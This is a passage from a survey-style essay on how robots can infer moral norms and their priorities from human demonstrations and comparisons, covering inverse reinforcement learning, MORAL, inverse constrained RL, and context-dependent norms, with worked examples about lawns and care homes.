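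Later results extend these limits and sometimes soften them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for continuous states and actions. It adds that rewards are unconstrained in situations that never arise, which for a norm learner include every conflict that the setting rules out. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can yield rewards that work in other environments, even if they don't identify the true rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also aims for rewards that preserve how agents respond to each other instead of exact recovery. A robot doesn't need the true weights if every set of weights that still fits the data recommends the same action.

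*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who brings the same background values to many tasks, each with its own known reward. It calls two sets of values behaviourally equivalent if both lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task, and proves that this happens only when they differ by the same constant in every state. Any other difference would change the best behaviour in some task, so a learner that can choose the tasks can find the values by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. In the lawn example, if the violation cost is between 0 and 8 minutes, the learner first sets a task in which crossing saves 4 minutes. If the walker goes round, the violation cost is at least 4 minutes, and in the next task crossing saves 6. Ten tests narrow the range to about half a second, if the walker never makes a mistake.

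When the learner does not choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee that it will find the values. They can limit how many serious mistakes it makes, meaning those above a set tolerance, if a person demonstrates the right behaviour after each one. The limit is high, however. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in their proof allows about 1,065 serious mistakes. A mistake just above the tolerance also counts the same as a disastrous one, so a robot could stay well within the limit and still let the towel catch fire.

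They also show that demonstrations cannot teach a robot about a difference that stays the same across the available options. If entering the bathroom always breaks privacy and politeness together, and nothing else breaks either, the robot can learn only the sum of their weights from behaviour there. Weights of 2 and 1.5 would fit as well as 1 and 2.5, so the robot could not determine how much weight to give an interruption that invades nobody's privacy.

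### Values or mistakes?

All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. Any reward fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. In the logistic rule, for example, reversing the signs of $\beta$ and every cost leaves every probability unchanged. The carer who knocks may value privacy, or may want to violate it and be consistently bad at doing so.

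Varied environments do not help, because the perverse explanation predicts the same behaviour as the realistic one in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it also can't be rejected as too complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so a pair that does only that, by rewarding whatever the person in fact did, is about as short as possible. A realistic account has to add details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing all the signs in that account makes it hardly any longer.

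The claim about reversed signs is proven, assuming a reasonable programming language. The claim that realistic accounts must be longer is a conjecture, supported by examples of how complex and variable human judgments of rationality are.

One objection is that people work out each other's values all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. They also consider it promising to start by assuming that people are roughly rational and let the data correct the details. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead uses several imperfect demonstrators, with a stated limit on how far each falls short of the best behaviour. Under certain conditions, finitely many such demonstrators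 are enough to rule out every reward that would lead the learner badly astray. However, someone has to supply these limits, because they cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

The replies work against far-fetched possibilities, such as carers secretly hating privacy, which designers of a household robot don't need to worry about. The result matters more for judgments, slips and vices that look alike in a record of behaviour. Asking people or watching how bystanders react helps to tell these apart only if the learner assumes that the answers are sincere or that the reactions reflect the norm. Those assumptions are much safer than assuming that every regular breach expresses a priority.

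### Staging conflicts and choosing questions

If conflicts seldom arise naturally, researchers can construct them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses language models to write scenarios in which two pieces of advice serve different values. Other models then check whether the two sides really conflict and are comparably defensible, and reject scenarios whose wording favours one side. The main value on each side must match one of the two that the scenario was meant to test, but the models also label up to four secondary values per side. These labels help because a scenario that seems to set safety against privacy may also involve politeness on the privacy side, and a learner that ignored this would attribute the combined weight of both to privacy. However, language models decide what counts as a real conflict, and people might see a resolution that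 the models missed.

Comparisons are especially useful for learning norms because people can compare two courses of action that they would never take. The carer who would have moved the heater can still say whether it is worse to barge in or to leave the towel at risk. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possible rewards more than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows only that the best course beats others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two courses. In the paper's example with just five pieces of feedback, however, demonstrations narrowed the rewards more, because each one shows that a course beats many alternatives at once. Demonstrations would lose that advantage for learning priorities if they contained no conflicts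 between norms.

Larian and colleagues also proved that one environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, and they tested a method that picks environments and feedback to cover the gaps. One test used 50 small mazes with different layouts but the same rewards. Touching lava carried by far the heaviest penalty. On ten mazes set aside for testing, rewards learned from the feedback the method chose led to almost no loss, while the same amount of random feedback left clear losses. Random comparisons did especially badly because two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava. The chosen comparisons came from 7.5 mazes on average and the random ones from 7.9, so a wider variety of mazes does not explain the gain. But the teacher in this test knew the true rewards and never made an error, while a robot still learning the weights has to choose its questions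 without knowing the true rewards.

### Norms from demonstrations, weights from comparisons

In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) used ten human demonstrations to teach a robot to rescue lost workers. The demonstrators headed for the workers and ignored the robot's other task, so their behaviour did not show how to balance the two, and Peschl varied the balance by hand. A successor, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), uses demonstrations and human judgments for different purposes, and learns the balance by asking people for judgments.

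MORAL learns a separate reward from each demonstrator. A neural network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from an artificial agent's, while the agent learns to make them harder to tell apart. The network's scores serve as the reward. MORAL then combines these rewards, and the reward for the robot's main task if there is one, in a weighted sum. It initially treats all sets of non-negative weights up to a fixed size as equally likely. The robot trains with the average of the possible weights, and a person chooses the better of two of its trajectories. MORAL uses this choice and the logistic rule to update the probability of each set of weights, and the cycle repeats.

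To choose a question, MORAL gives each pair of trajectories $i$ and $j$ the score

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(i \succ j)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(j \succ i)]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over the weights that are still possible and $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that the person prefers $i$. A high score means that either answer would rule out a good deal. Suppose the only candidates are the weights 3, 2, 1.5 and 5, 2, 1.5, and that they are equally likely. Asking whether to break safety or privacy scores 0.16, because both candidates predict the same answer. Asking about the owner in the bath and on the phone scores 0.40. If the person says to go in, the probability that safety weighs 5 rises from 50% to 68%, and four such answers would raise it to 96%.

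A pair of identical trajectories would get the highest possible score, 0.5, because the person would be equally likely to choose either, even though the answer would provide no information. MORAL searches among randomly sampled trajectories, so exact duplicates are unlikely, but near-duplicates could still lead to uninformative questions.

In the first experiment, a robot on a small grid had 75 steps to rescue six people and spend time at a fire extinguisher. The demonstrations came from a computer agent that only rescued people. A program answered the robot's questions by always preferring more people saved, using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. Weights can reproduce this strict ranking here because the time is limited and people come in whole numbers. After ten questions, the robot reliably saved everyone but neglected the fire. The table compares its results after 25 questions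 with those of an established method that learns one reward from comparisons alone.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Comparisons only | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

Better questions only partly explain why MORAL needed 40 times fewer of them. It also had 50 demonstrations and the true reward for tending the fire, while the other method had to learn everything from comparisons. The result still shows that a robot needs far fewer comparisons when they only have to set the balance between rewards it already has.

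In the second experiment, the demonstrators' priorities conflicted. On a larger grid, a robot had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, which was too few to do everything. One artificial demonstrator helped people and another cleaned, and both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues tried many target ratios between the three tasks, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned. After 25 simulated answers, most of the resulting policies came close to their targets. Policies that favoured deliveries broke more vases, because the delivery reward did not depend on them.

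Peschl and colleagues also removed the delivery reward and had the program always rank the trajectory with more broken vases higher. The robot still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators had avoided vases and no mixture of their rewards with non-negative weights could favour breaking them. This limit protects shared norms from malicious answers, but it would also prevent an honest person from teaching the robot to break a vase to reach someone who had collapsed.

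MORAL attaches weights to demonstrators rather than norms, so helping people and sparing vases share one weight if the same person demonstrated both. No comparison can then separate them, just as no behaviour could separate privacy from politeness when entering always broke both. Demonstrations that each concern a single norm would avoid this, but people seldom behave that way outside a laboratory. Peschl and colleagues also found that the learned rewards worked less well for training a new agent, so weights that suit one robot may not suit another.

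With randomly chosen questions, 50 answers gave a worse match to the target than 25, while the match kept improving with questions MORAL selected. When the program answering the questions did so at random 10% of the time, the mismatch rose sharply, although MORAL's questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions with error-free answers. Half of all random answers are right, so 30% random answers means 15% wrong ones, slightly more than Boerstler and colleagues found on the most disputed kidney pairs. But MORAL selects close calls, where people waver most, and people's errors are less evenly spread than the program's.

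## Telling hard constraints from soft costs

Methods that learn weights, such as MORAL, assume that a large enough gain can outweigh any norm. This may not hold for a carer who has never walked in on a resident. Perhaps nothing so far has justified the intrusion, or perhaps the carer would refuse whatever was at stake. A robot that learns from this carer needs to distinguish the two cases, because the difference matters most in emergencies that the carer's record does not include.

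Researchers use three notions here that are easy to confuse. A *hard constraint* is a limit that an agent may never cross, whatever the gain. A *soft cost* is a finite penalty for each violation, which a large enough gain can outweigh. A *cost budget* is a cap on the average total cost of behaviour, which allows some violations if they are rare enough. Suppose walkers at the lawn make no mistakes and want to save time. How often they cross depends on which of these the norm is:

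| Minutes saved by crossing | Hard constraint | Soft cost of 4.4 minutes | Budget of one crossing in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on eight days in ten, 6 on one, 20 on one | Never | Two days in ten | One day in ten |
| 3 every day | Never | Never | One day in ten |
| 20 every day | Never | Every day | One day in ten |

People with a soft cost cross when doing so saves enough time, but people with a budget use it even to save three minutes, because they have no reason to leave it unused.

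The term "soft constraint" can mean either a soft cost or a budget. Glazier and colleagues use it for a soft cost, the penalty that MESC-IRL subtracts from the reward. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use it for a budget. In their example, a limit of three units of energy applies to every trajectory if it is a hard constraint, but only to the average across trajectories if it is a soft one.

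Budgets come from the *constrained MDP*, which adds to an ordinary MDP a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action in each state and a threshold $\epsilon$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If crossing the lawn costs 1, each day's walk is one trajectory and there is no discounting, the budget in the table is a threshold of 0.1. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the constraint is hard when the threshold equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which is usually 0, and soft when the threshold is higher. A soft cost needs no threshold, because it is already part of the reward.

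A budget is an odd way to represent most moral norms. If the budget is an expected cost of 0.1 per run, a robot may commit a violation with a cost of 1 in one run out of ten, or a violation with a cost of 100 in one run out of a thousand. Violations within the budget also carry no penalty, so the robot has no reason to avoid them, which is reasonable for energy use but not for walking in on people.

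### Comparing plans with behaviour

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) infers the constraints that an expert agent obeys, usually assuming that the agent's goal is known. Most ICRL methods repeat two steps until the planner's behaviour matches the expert's. First, the planner finds the best way to reach the goal under the constraints inferred so far. Then the learner compares this plan with the expert's behaviour and forbids something that the planner does and the expert avoids.

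*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges, the quicker of which has a lion on it. The simulator leaves out the lion, so the planner takes the quicker bridge. The expert takes the slower one, so the learner forbids the quicker bridge, even though it has no information about the lion.

An early version of the method appears in Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the maximum-entropy model, as MESC-IRL does, but gives every forbidden trajectory a probability of zero. If no demonstration in the set $D$ breaks the constraints $C$, the probability of the demonstrations is

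$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\tau \in D} \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\tau)}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward of trajectory $\tau$. If any demonstration breaks them, the probability is zero. Forbidding a trajectory makes $Z(C)$ smaller and every remaining trajectory more likely. The best constraints are therefore those that rule out as much of the planner's expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the expert did.

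Suppose crossing the lawn saves 3 minutes, and ten walkers in a row go round. Without a constraint, each has about a 5% chance of going round, so the chance that all ten do is about 6 in 100 trillion. Under a ban on crossing, that chance is 100%. But if even one walker had crossed, the observations would be impossible under the ban, so the method could not infer a ban. A soft cost of 3 + ln 9, or about 5.2 minutes, would explain nine walkers going round and one crossing.

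Without further restrictions, the constraints that best fit the demonstrations would forbid everything that no demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding prohibitions one at a time. At each step, their algorithm forbids the single state, action or feature that rules out the most remaining probability. It stops when another prohibition would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but they prove that two prohibitions chosen this way rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that the figure never falls below 63% however many the algorithm adds.

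On a grid of 81 squares, the algorithm found real constraints on a state, an action and a feature from 100 simulated demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever do that. Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, after learning the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle, though it also forbade three squares outside it. But an obstacle is a much easier case than a norm, because people in a hurry may break a norm, whereas they don't walk through obstacles.

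When actions have uncertain results, a ban on reaching a bad state could rule out every action. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) therefore infers the expert's tolerance for risk along with the constraints. As Liu and colleagues describe it, an action is allowed if its chance of leading to a forbidden state is below a learned limit. This limit applies to each action separately, so an agent cannot make up for one reckless action by being careful otherwise, as it could with a budget.

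Anwar and colleagues extended ICRL to tasks with too many states to list. They replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network that estimates how likely the constraints are to allow a given action in a given state. Training raises this estimate for what the expert does and lowers it for what the planner does, with a penalty for forbidding too much. In one test, driving over certain tiles on a track earned points. The planner moved back and forth over one tile, while the expert drove round the track as intended. After training, the planner drove round the track too.

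In other tests, two simulated legged robots had to learn not to go too far backwards, although moving backwards was easier for them than moving forwards. ICRL performed as well as the expert, and so did a variant of an established imitation method. But when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from one of these robots to a robot of another shape and to one with two disabled legs, only the constraints from ICRL let the new robots reach expert performance. Those from the imitation method forbade so much that the robots got less reward than robots that ignored the constraints. Counting violations alone would not have revealed this failure, because the robots committed none.

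Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, but their algorithm also uses the other two notions. The network never gives an action a probability of exactly 1 of being allowed, so every action has some cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero. They instead use a very small budget and enforce it through a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training.

Gaurav and colleagues learn a cost function when a budget limits a policy's average cost. Their method alternates between finding the best policy within the budget and adjusting the cost function. Each adjustment raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. Eventually every policy that earns more than the expert is over budget. They prove that an idealised version of the method, though not the practical one, ends up behaving like the expert if no other policy earns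 the expert's reward.

In four small simulated tasks, Gaurav and colleagues' method learned constraints with a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.08 relative to the true ones. The error was 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method, which may have needed more tuning. Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of German motorway traffic to learn which combinations of speed and distance from the car ahead drivers avoid. Their method gave a high cost to fewer of the situations drivers had been in.

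These tests don't show whether the method can distinguish a budget from a hard constraint, because Gaurav and colleagues set the budget in advance. They had to fix the scale somehow, since doubling both the costs and the budget doesn't change which policies are allowed. For the same reason, the learned numbers are not violation costs. A cost of 0.8 measures how quickly an act uses up the budget, not how many minutes it is worth or how it compares with violating another norm.

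### When different rules predict the same behaviour

If nobody in the data breaks a norm, the data give only a lower limit on its cost. Suppose 100 walkers could each save 10 minutes by crossing the lawn, and none does. Under the logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1$, this outcome would have only a 5% chance if the cost were 13.5 minutes, so the true cost is probably higher. But the outcome would be 99.997% certain with a cost of 25 minutes and 100% certain with a hard constraint. A method that picks the most probable explanation will choose the hard constraint, though the data provide negligible evidence for it over a 25-minute cost.

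The lower limit depends much more on how much time the violation would save than on how many walkers refuse it. With 1,000 walkers, the limit rises only from 13.5 to 15.8 minutes. If everyone has the same cost, a single walker who turned down a saving of an hour would put it at 57 minutes.

Records that contain violations can be ambiguous too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under two conditions, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty. The conditions are that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and that the objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, such as the logistic rule's bonus for randomness.

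One of their examples has two actions, worth 0 and 2, and lets the agent take the better one at most three quarters of the time. In the lawn case, crossing would save 2 minutes and a budget would allow it on at most 75% of days. People would cross on 88% of days without the budget and 75% with it. A soft cost of 0.9 minutes with no budget would also give 75%, so the two explanations can be told apart only when the saving changes. If crossing saves 4 minutes, people with the soft cost cross on 96% of days and people with the budget still cross on 75%. If it saves 1 minute, the figures are 52% and 73%.

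Both conditions matter. A budget of zero leaves no room to spare, and under the logistic rule no finite penalty reduces the chance of crossing to zero, though a large one comes very close. Without the randomness, the best behaviour under the budget is still among the best under the penalty, but other behaviours can be equally good. For a walker who makes no mistakes, a penalty of exactly 2 minutes makes crossing and going round equally good, so crossing every day, which would exceed the budget, is as good as crossing on 75% of days.

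Two explanations that fit the same behaviour can lead a robot to act differently in a new environment, as Liu and colleagues show with an example of two paths. The shorter path is worth 10 and passes through a certain spot, and the longer one is worth 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the longer path. A learner could explain this by inferring either that the spot is off limits or that passing through it carries a penalty of 1.5, which makes the shorter path worth 8.5. If the longer path is worth only 8 in a new environment, the agent that learned the penalty takes the shorter path, because 8.5 is more than 8, while the agent that learned the constraint still takes the longer one.

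Liu and colleagues use the example to argue that constraints carry over to new environments more reliably. They do if the spot really is off limits. But if the expert's true cost was 1.5, the constrained agent is the one that makes the mistake. It would take the longer path even if that path were worth −1,000 because someone would bleed to death on the way. The penalty of 1.5 was also an arbitrary choice. Any penalty above 1 explains the expert's behaviour, and any penalty above 2 would also have kept the agent away from the spot in the new environment.

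Some ICRL methods estimate uncertainty about the constraints instead of choosing one answer. Liu and colleagues describe one that estimates a probability for each possible set of constraints, and another that returns a constraint at least as strict as the true one with a chosen level of confidence. Both help when it is unclear what the expert avoids, but choosing the stricter constraint makes sense only if refusing to act does little harm.

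### Learning what makes failure unavoidable

Even when a norm is a hard constraint, ICRL may not learn the norm itself. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who steers through a forest without hitting a tree. They prove that an idealised ICRL method infers all the states from which a crash is unavoidable, such as being close to a tree and moving too fast to stop or turn, rather than where the trees are. A driver avoids the trees exactly when they avoid those states, so safe demonstrations cannot show which of the two the driver is avoiding.

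The learned constraint then depends on what the demonstrator can do. Suppose a resident needs medicine at noon, and the carer takes five minutes to walk in from the garden. The carer is never in the garden after 11:55, so a learner may infer that being there later is forbidden. A robot that needs ten minutes would obey this constraint and deliver the medicine late. A robot that needs one minute would come in earlier than it has to. The norm about medicine is the same for all three, but the learned constraint suits only the carer. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against directly transferring learned constraints to machines that work differently.

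The result is useful when the machine stays the same, because the machine can use it to act before failure becomes unavoidable. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use learned constraints to train safety filters, which change a controller's commands only as much as safety requires. In four simulated tasks, including steering a car and flying a small drone, the filters outperformed two existing methods and did about as well as filters trained with the correct labels for safe and unsafe states.

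Yang and Sibai also note that the learned constraint will be too strict if the expert avoids some safe states for another reason. This is a serious problem for norms. Someone may walk round the lawn to look at the roses or keep their shoes dry, and a learner that accounts only for walking time will wrongly attribute the detour to the sign.

In the ICRL loop, a learner may also have to break the constraint in order to learn it. If the planner acts in the real world, its early plans will include violations. Some methods use recorded data instead, but the recordings include behaviour that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method learns from them to predict the results of actions, then generates slightly altered versions of each demonstration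 that would have earned more reward and treats these as examples of what the constraint forbids. It also uses the standard fact about constrained problems that if an expert could do better by going further in some direction and doesn't, a constraint must be stopping it. In simulated robot control tasks, the method needed less data than earlier methods that work from recordings, learned constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour.

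The method assumes the constraint is hard and the reward is known, so it treats every higher-reward option the expert declined as forbidden. If a walker declines to save 3 minutes by crossing the lawn, the method will forbid crossing, even if the walker would have crossed to save 5. It is a good way to learn a hard constraint safely, but it would also treat any soft cost as a hard constraint.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, teach an agent to act safely without trying to recover the constraints. They object to judging a trajectory by multiplying the chances that its steps are safe. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance, the trajectory scores only 36%, which can make an agent too cautious. An agent can also become too bold if high rewards draw it into unfamiliar states whose safety is uncertain.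 Their method, SafeQIL, values each step separately and aims to avoid valuing unfamiliar steps above similar ones in the demonstrations. This lets the agent learn how to get back to safety after a bad step. A robot that has already broken a norm needs that ability, and a list of forbidden states does not provide it. But SafeQIL has to explore while it learns, and it produces neither a constraint nor a cost that a person could check.

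### What evidence would tell them apart

The table at the start of this section suggests that the most useful test is to vary how much people gain by breaking the norm, because observing more people at the same small gain can't distinguish between the possibilities. If violations rise steadily with the gain, the norm has a soft cost, and the gain at which people switch shows its size. If violations level off at some rate however large the gain becomes, a budget is more likely. If nobody breaks the norm even for a very large gain, the cost is either very high or infinite.

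With a lasting allowance, such as three late arrivals a month, another sign would be that people become more careful as they use it up. The budgets in constrained MDPs need not produce this pattern, because they limit an average over many trajectories and don't require the agent to remember earlier ones.

A single deliberate violation shows that a norm is not a hard constraint for that person, but an accidental violation does not. A method like Scobee and Sastry's treats both the same way, because it drops a constraint as soon as any demonstration violates it. They suggest that future work allow for occasional violations. A learner that did so would need some evidence about why each violation happened, such as whether the person had seen the sign.

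Norm conflicts are especially informative. If every available action breaks a norm, a person who treats all of those norms as hard has no permitted action. People still act in such situations, and if their choices follow a pattern, at least one of the norms gives way to another. The norm that gives way may nevertheless rank strictly above lesser norms.

Researchers cannot ethically stage the strongest temptations to break a norm, so they would have to ask about them. A single answer to "Would you ever walk in without knocking, and what would it take?" could distinguish a hard constraint from a high cost, which observing thousands of ordinary days could not do. But people may say "never" because they have not thought of an emergency that would change their answer, so researchers should follow up with specific cases, such as smoke under the door.

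### Is any human norm truly hard?

Scobee and Sastry treat a speed limit of 100 km/h as the same kind of constraint as the top acceleration of a car's engine. Glazier and colleagues open their paper by asking whether we should break the speed limit in an emergency. People do break speed limits, but no driver can accelerate faster than the engine allows. The rule book makes the speed limit a hard constraint, but most drivers treat it as a soft cost. The same is probably true of most household norms, including privacy, since hardly anyone would leave a resident in a fire to avoid seeing them undressed.

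The best candidates for hard norms are a few prohibitions on acts such as torture. Some moral traditions hold that these acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and many people say they would never commit them. Their behaviour cannot prove that they would make no exceptions, because an extremely high violation cost would produce the same behaviour. But a person can always obey such a norm by refraining from the act.

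By contrast, a norm about outcomes such as "Never let anyone come to harm" cannot be hard in practice, because nearly every action, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm. People who would never kill someone on purpose still drive to work, for example, even though they could kill someone on the way. Gaurav and colleagues make the same point about machines, which can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero when results are uncertain.

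Whether a machine should treat a norm as hard is a separate question from whether people do. A robot with a soft cost for entering bedrooms at night will go in whenever it believes the gain is large enough, and that belief may come from a faulty smoke sensor or a lie. A hard limit would prevent that mistake, but it would also keep the robot out during a real fire. The choice depends on how often the robot is wrong about emergencies and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Demonstrations by people who seldom misjudged emergencies cannot provide either figure.

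## When context changes the priorities

A weight or constraint learned in one situation may not hold in another. The norm may not apply in the new situation, may apply with a different weight, or may have an exception. Which of these is true affects what a robot should do in situations it has not seen.

Suppose the carers in a care home knock when they bring meals by day, but walk in without knocking on safety rounds at night. Walking in on a resident who is awake has a cost of 3. Knocking costs 0.1 by day, for the short delay, and 1 at night, because it wakes the resident. Perhaps the norm about knocking doesn't apply when the resident is asleep, so walking in then costs nothing. Perhaps it still applies, but with a weight of only 0.5. Or perhaps it applies day and night with a weight of 3, except on safety rounds. All three explanations fit what the carers do, but they predict different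 behaviour in new situations:

| New situation | Norm does not cover sleepers | Lower weight for sleepers | Exception for safety rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At night, the robot needs a chair from a sleeper's room, and getting one elsewhere costs 0.3 | Walk in | Go elsewhere | Go elsewhere |
| The same, but getting one elsewhere costs 0.8 | Walk in | Walk in | Go elsewhere |
| The robot makes a safety round by day | Knock | Knock | Walk in |

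The carers always make their rounds at night and their other visits by day, so observing more nights of the same rounds would not help. The learner needs to see a round by day or an errand at night. Surveys can have the same problem. When Li and colleagues' respondents changed their ratings with the severity of an emergency, the change alone did not show which of the three was responsible.

### Can fixed weights be right?

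In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) argues that how much a factor matters morally can depend on which other factors are present. A common way of arguing about morality assumes otherwise. James Rachels, for example, compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who lets his cousin drown for the same reason. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. That follows only if the difference between killing and letting die counts for the same amount in every case. *The Significance of Value Additivity* links the dispute to G. E. Moore's warning in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A knife and fork, for example, are worth more together than separately.

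If Kagan is right, one fixed weight per norm can be wrong no matter how much data it is estimated from. Suppose entering without knocking has a violation cost of 3, or 0 if the resident has told the robot to come straight in, and knocking always has a cost of 0. An additive model has one weight for not knocking and one for the invitation. To fit the uninvited cases, the weight for not knocking must be 3. The weight for the invitation must be 0, because the invitation makes no difference when the robot knocks. The model therefore assigns a cost of 3 to entering without knocking even when the robot was invited and the correct cost is 0.

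In practice, a fitting method would average over all residents. If nine in ten have given the invitation, the weight for not knocking would come out at about 0.3, which is ten times too low for the resident who gave none. A robot with this weight would walk into that resident's home whenever the penalty for knocking exceeded 0.3, although the penalty for walking in there is 3.

The usual fix is to add interaction terms to the model. Here, an extra term of −3 that applies only when the robot has an invitation and doesn't knock makes all the costs correct. Agrawal and colleagues repaired their Moral Machine model with terms of this kind. But interactions require a lot of data. With ten yes-or-no facts about the situation, an additive model of one norm needs 11 numbers, including a baseline. Adding an interaction for every pair of facts raises the total to 56, and letting every combination of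 facts matter raises it to 1,024. At 20 answers per number, the researcher would need 220, 1,120 or 20,480 answers for that one norm.

Many combinations are also rare. If three independent facts are each true in one situation in ten, all three are true in only one situation in 1,000. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) argue that deployed systems will inevitably face situations where no course of action satisfies every constraint, and that their training may not cover the contextual knowledge they need there.

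Another reply is to choose better features. *Is value additive?*, by the philosopher Schwarz, defends the view that a thing's goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, and starts from things that people want for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. People want others to knock as a way to avoid being startled or seen undressed. If the learner gives weights to being startled and being seen, those weights could stay fixed while the context determines whether walking in has either effect. This needs far fewer weights, but the learner has to know why people care about the norm and predict when those reasons apply.

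### When people think a rule may be broken

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied how people make exceptions to the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli, a single bathroom or airport security, and said whether various people could go to the front. The 25 cases included a customer who had dropped a soup spoon, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, and a passenger whose flight left in 20 minutes.

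These cases seem to involve all three kinds of context. The deli queue is for buying things, so it arguably doesn't cover someone who wants a clean spoon. The diabetic looks like an exception, and the late passenger has a strong reason that may outweigh the rule. Awad and colleagues also point out that a customer who wants tap water may delay the queue as much as one who wants to buy a soda, yet probably only the first could skip it. The length of the delay would not explain that difference.

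Participants also rated how much jumping the queue would help or harm the person doing it and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Acceptance varied by degrees from case to case, and whether the person wanted the queue's main service did not explain the variation. Verdicts correlated most strongly with ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect.

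Awad and colleagues infer that people do not follow a simple rule. The graded averages don't establish this, because they could also arise if each person followed a simple rule but people disagreed about, say, what a deli queue is for. The correlation is also hard to interpret. People may allow queue-jumping because they expect little harm if everyone does it, or they may rate the harm as small because they have already decided to allow it.

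The study also found that people judged queue-jumping differently at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom. But the reasons for jumping the queue also differed. For example, nobody at the deli had a flight to catch. The comparison therefore can't show whether the rule itself has a different weight at airports. Using the same reason in all three places, such as feeling sick, would have tested that.

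The researchers then built a model in which the situation affects people's estimates of the consequences, and those estimates affect the verdict. The place can also affect the verdict directly. In a 2025 summary, Awad and colleagues report that the best version predicted 78.7% of verdicts. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, was as accurate but took five times as long to train. The model is attractive mainly because estimates of harm can carry over to a queue nobody has been asked about. However, in the prediction task, the model was given each participant's own ratings of the consequences, which a robot at a new queue would have to estimate.

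### Learning which norms apply where

In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) represent each norm as a set of facts about the context and an action that is obligatory, forbidden or permitted when those facts hold. Each norm also has an interval between 0 and 1 that expresses uncertainty. In one example, the interval is 0.9 to 1 for the norm that forbids yelling in a library and 0.3 to 0.6 for the norm that forbids talking there.

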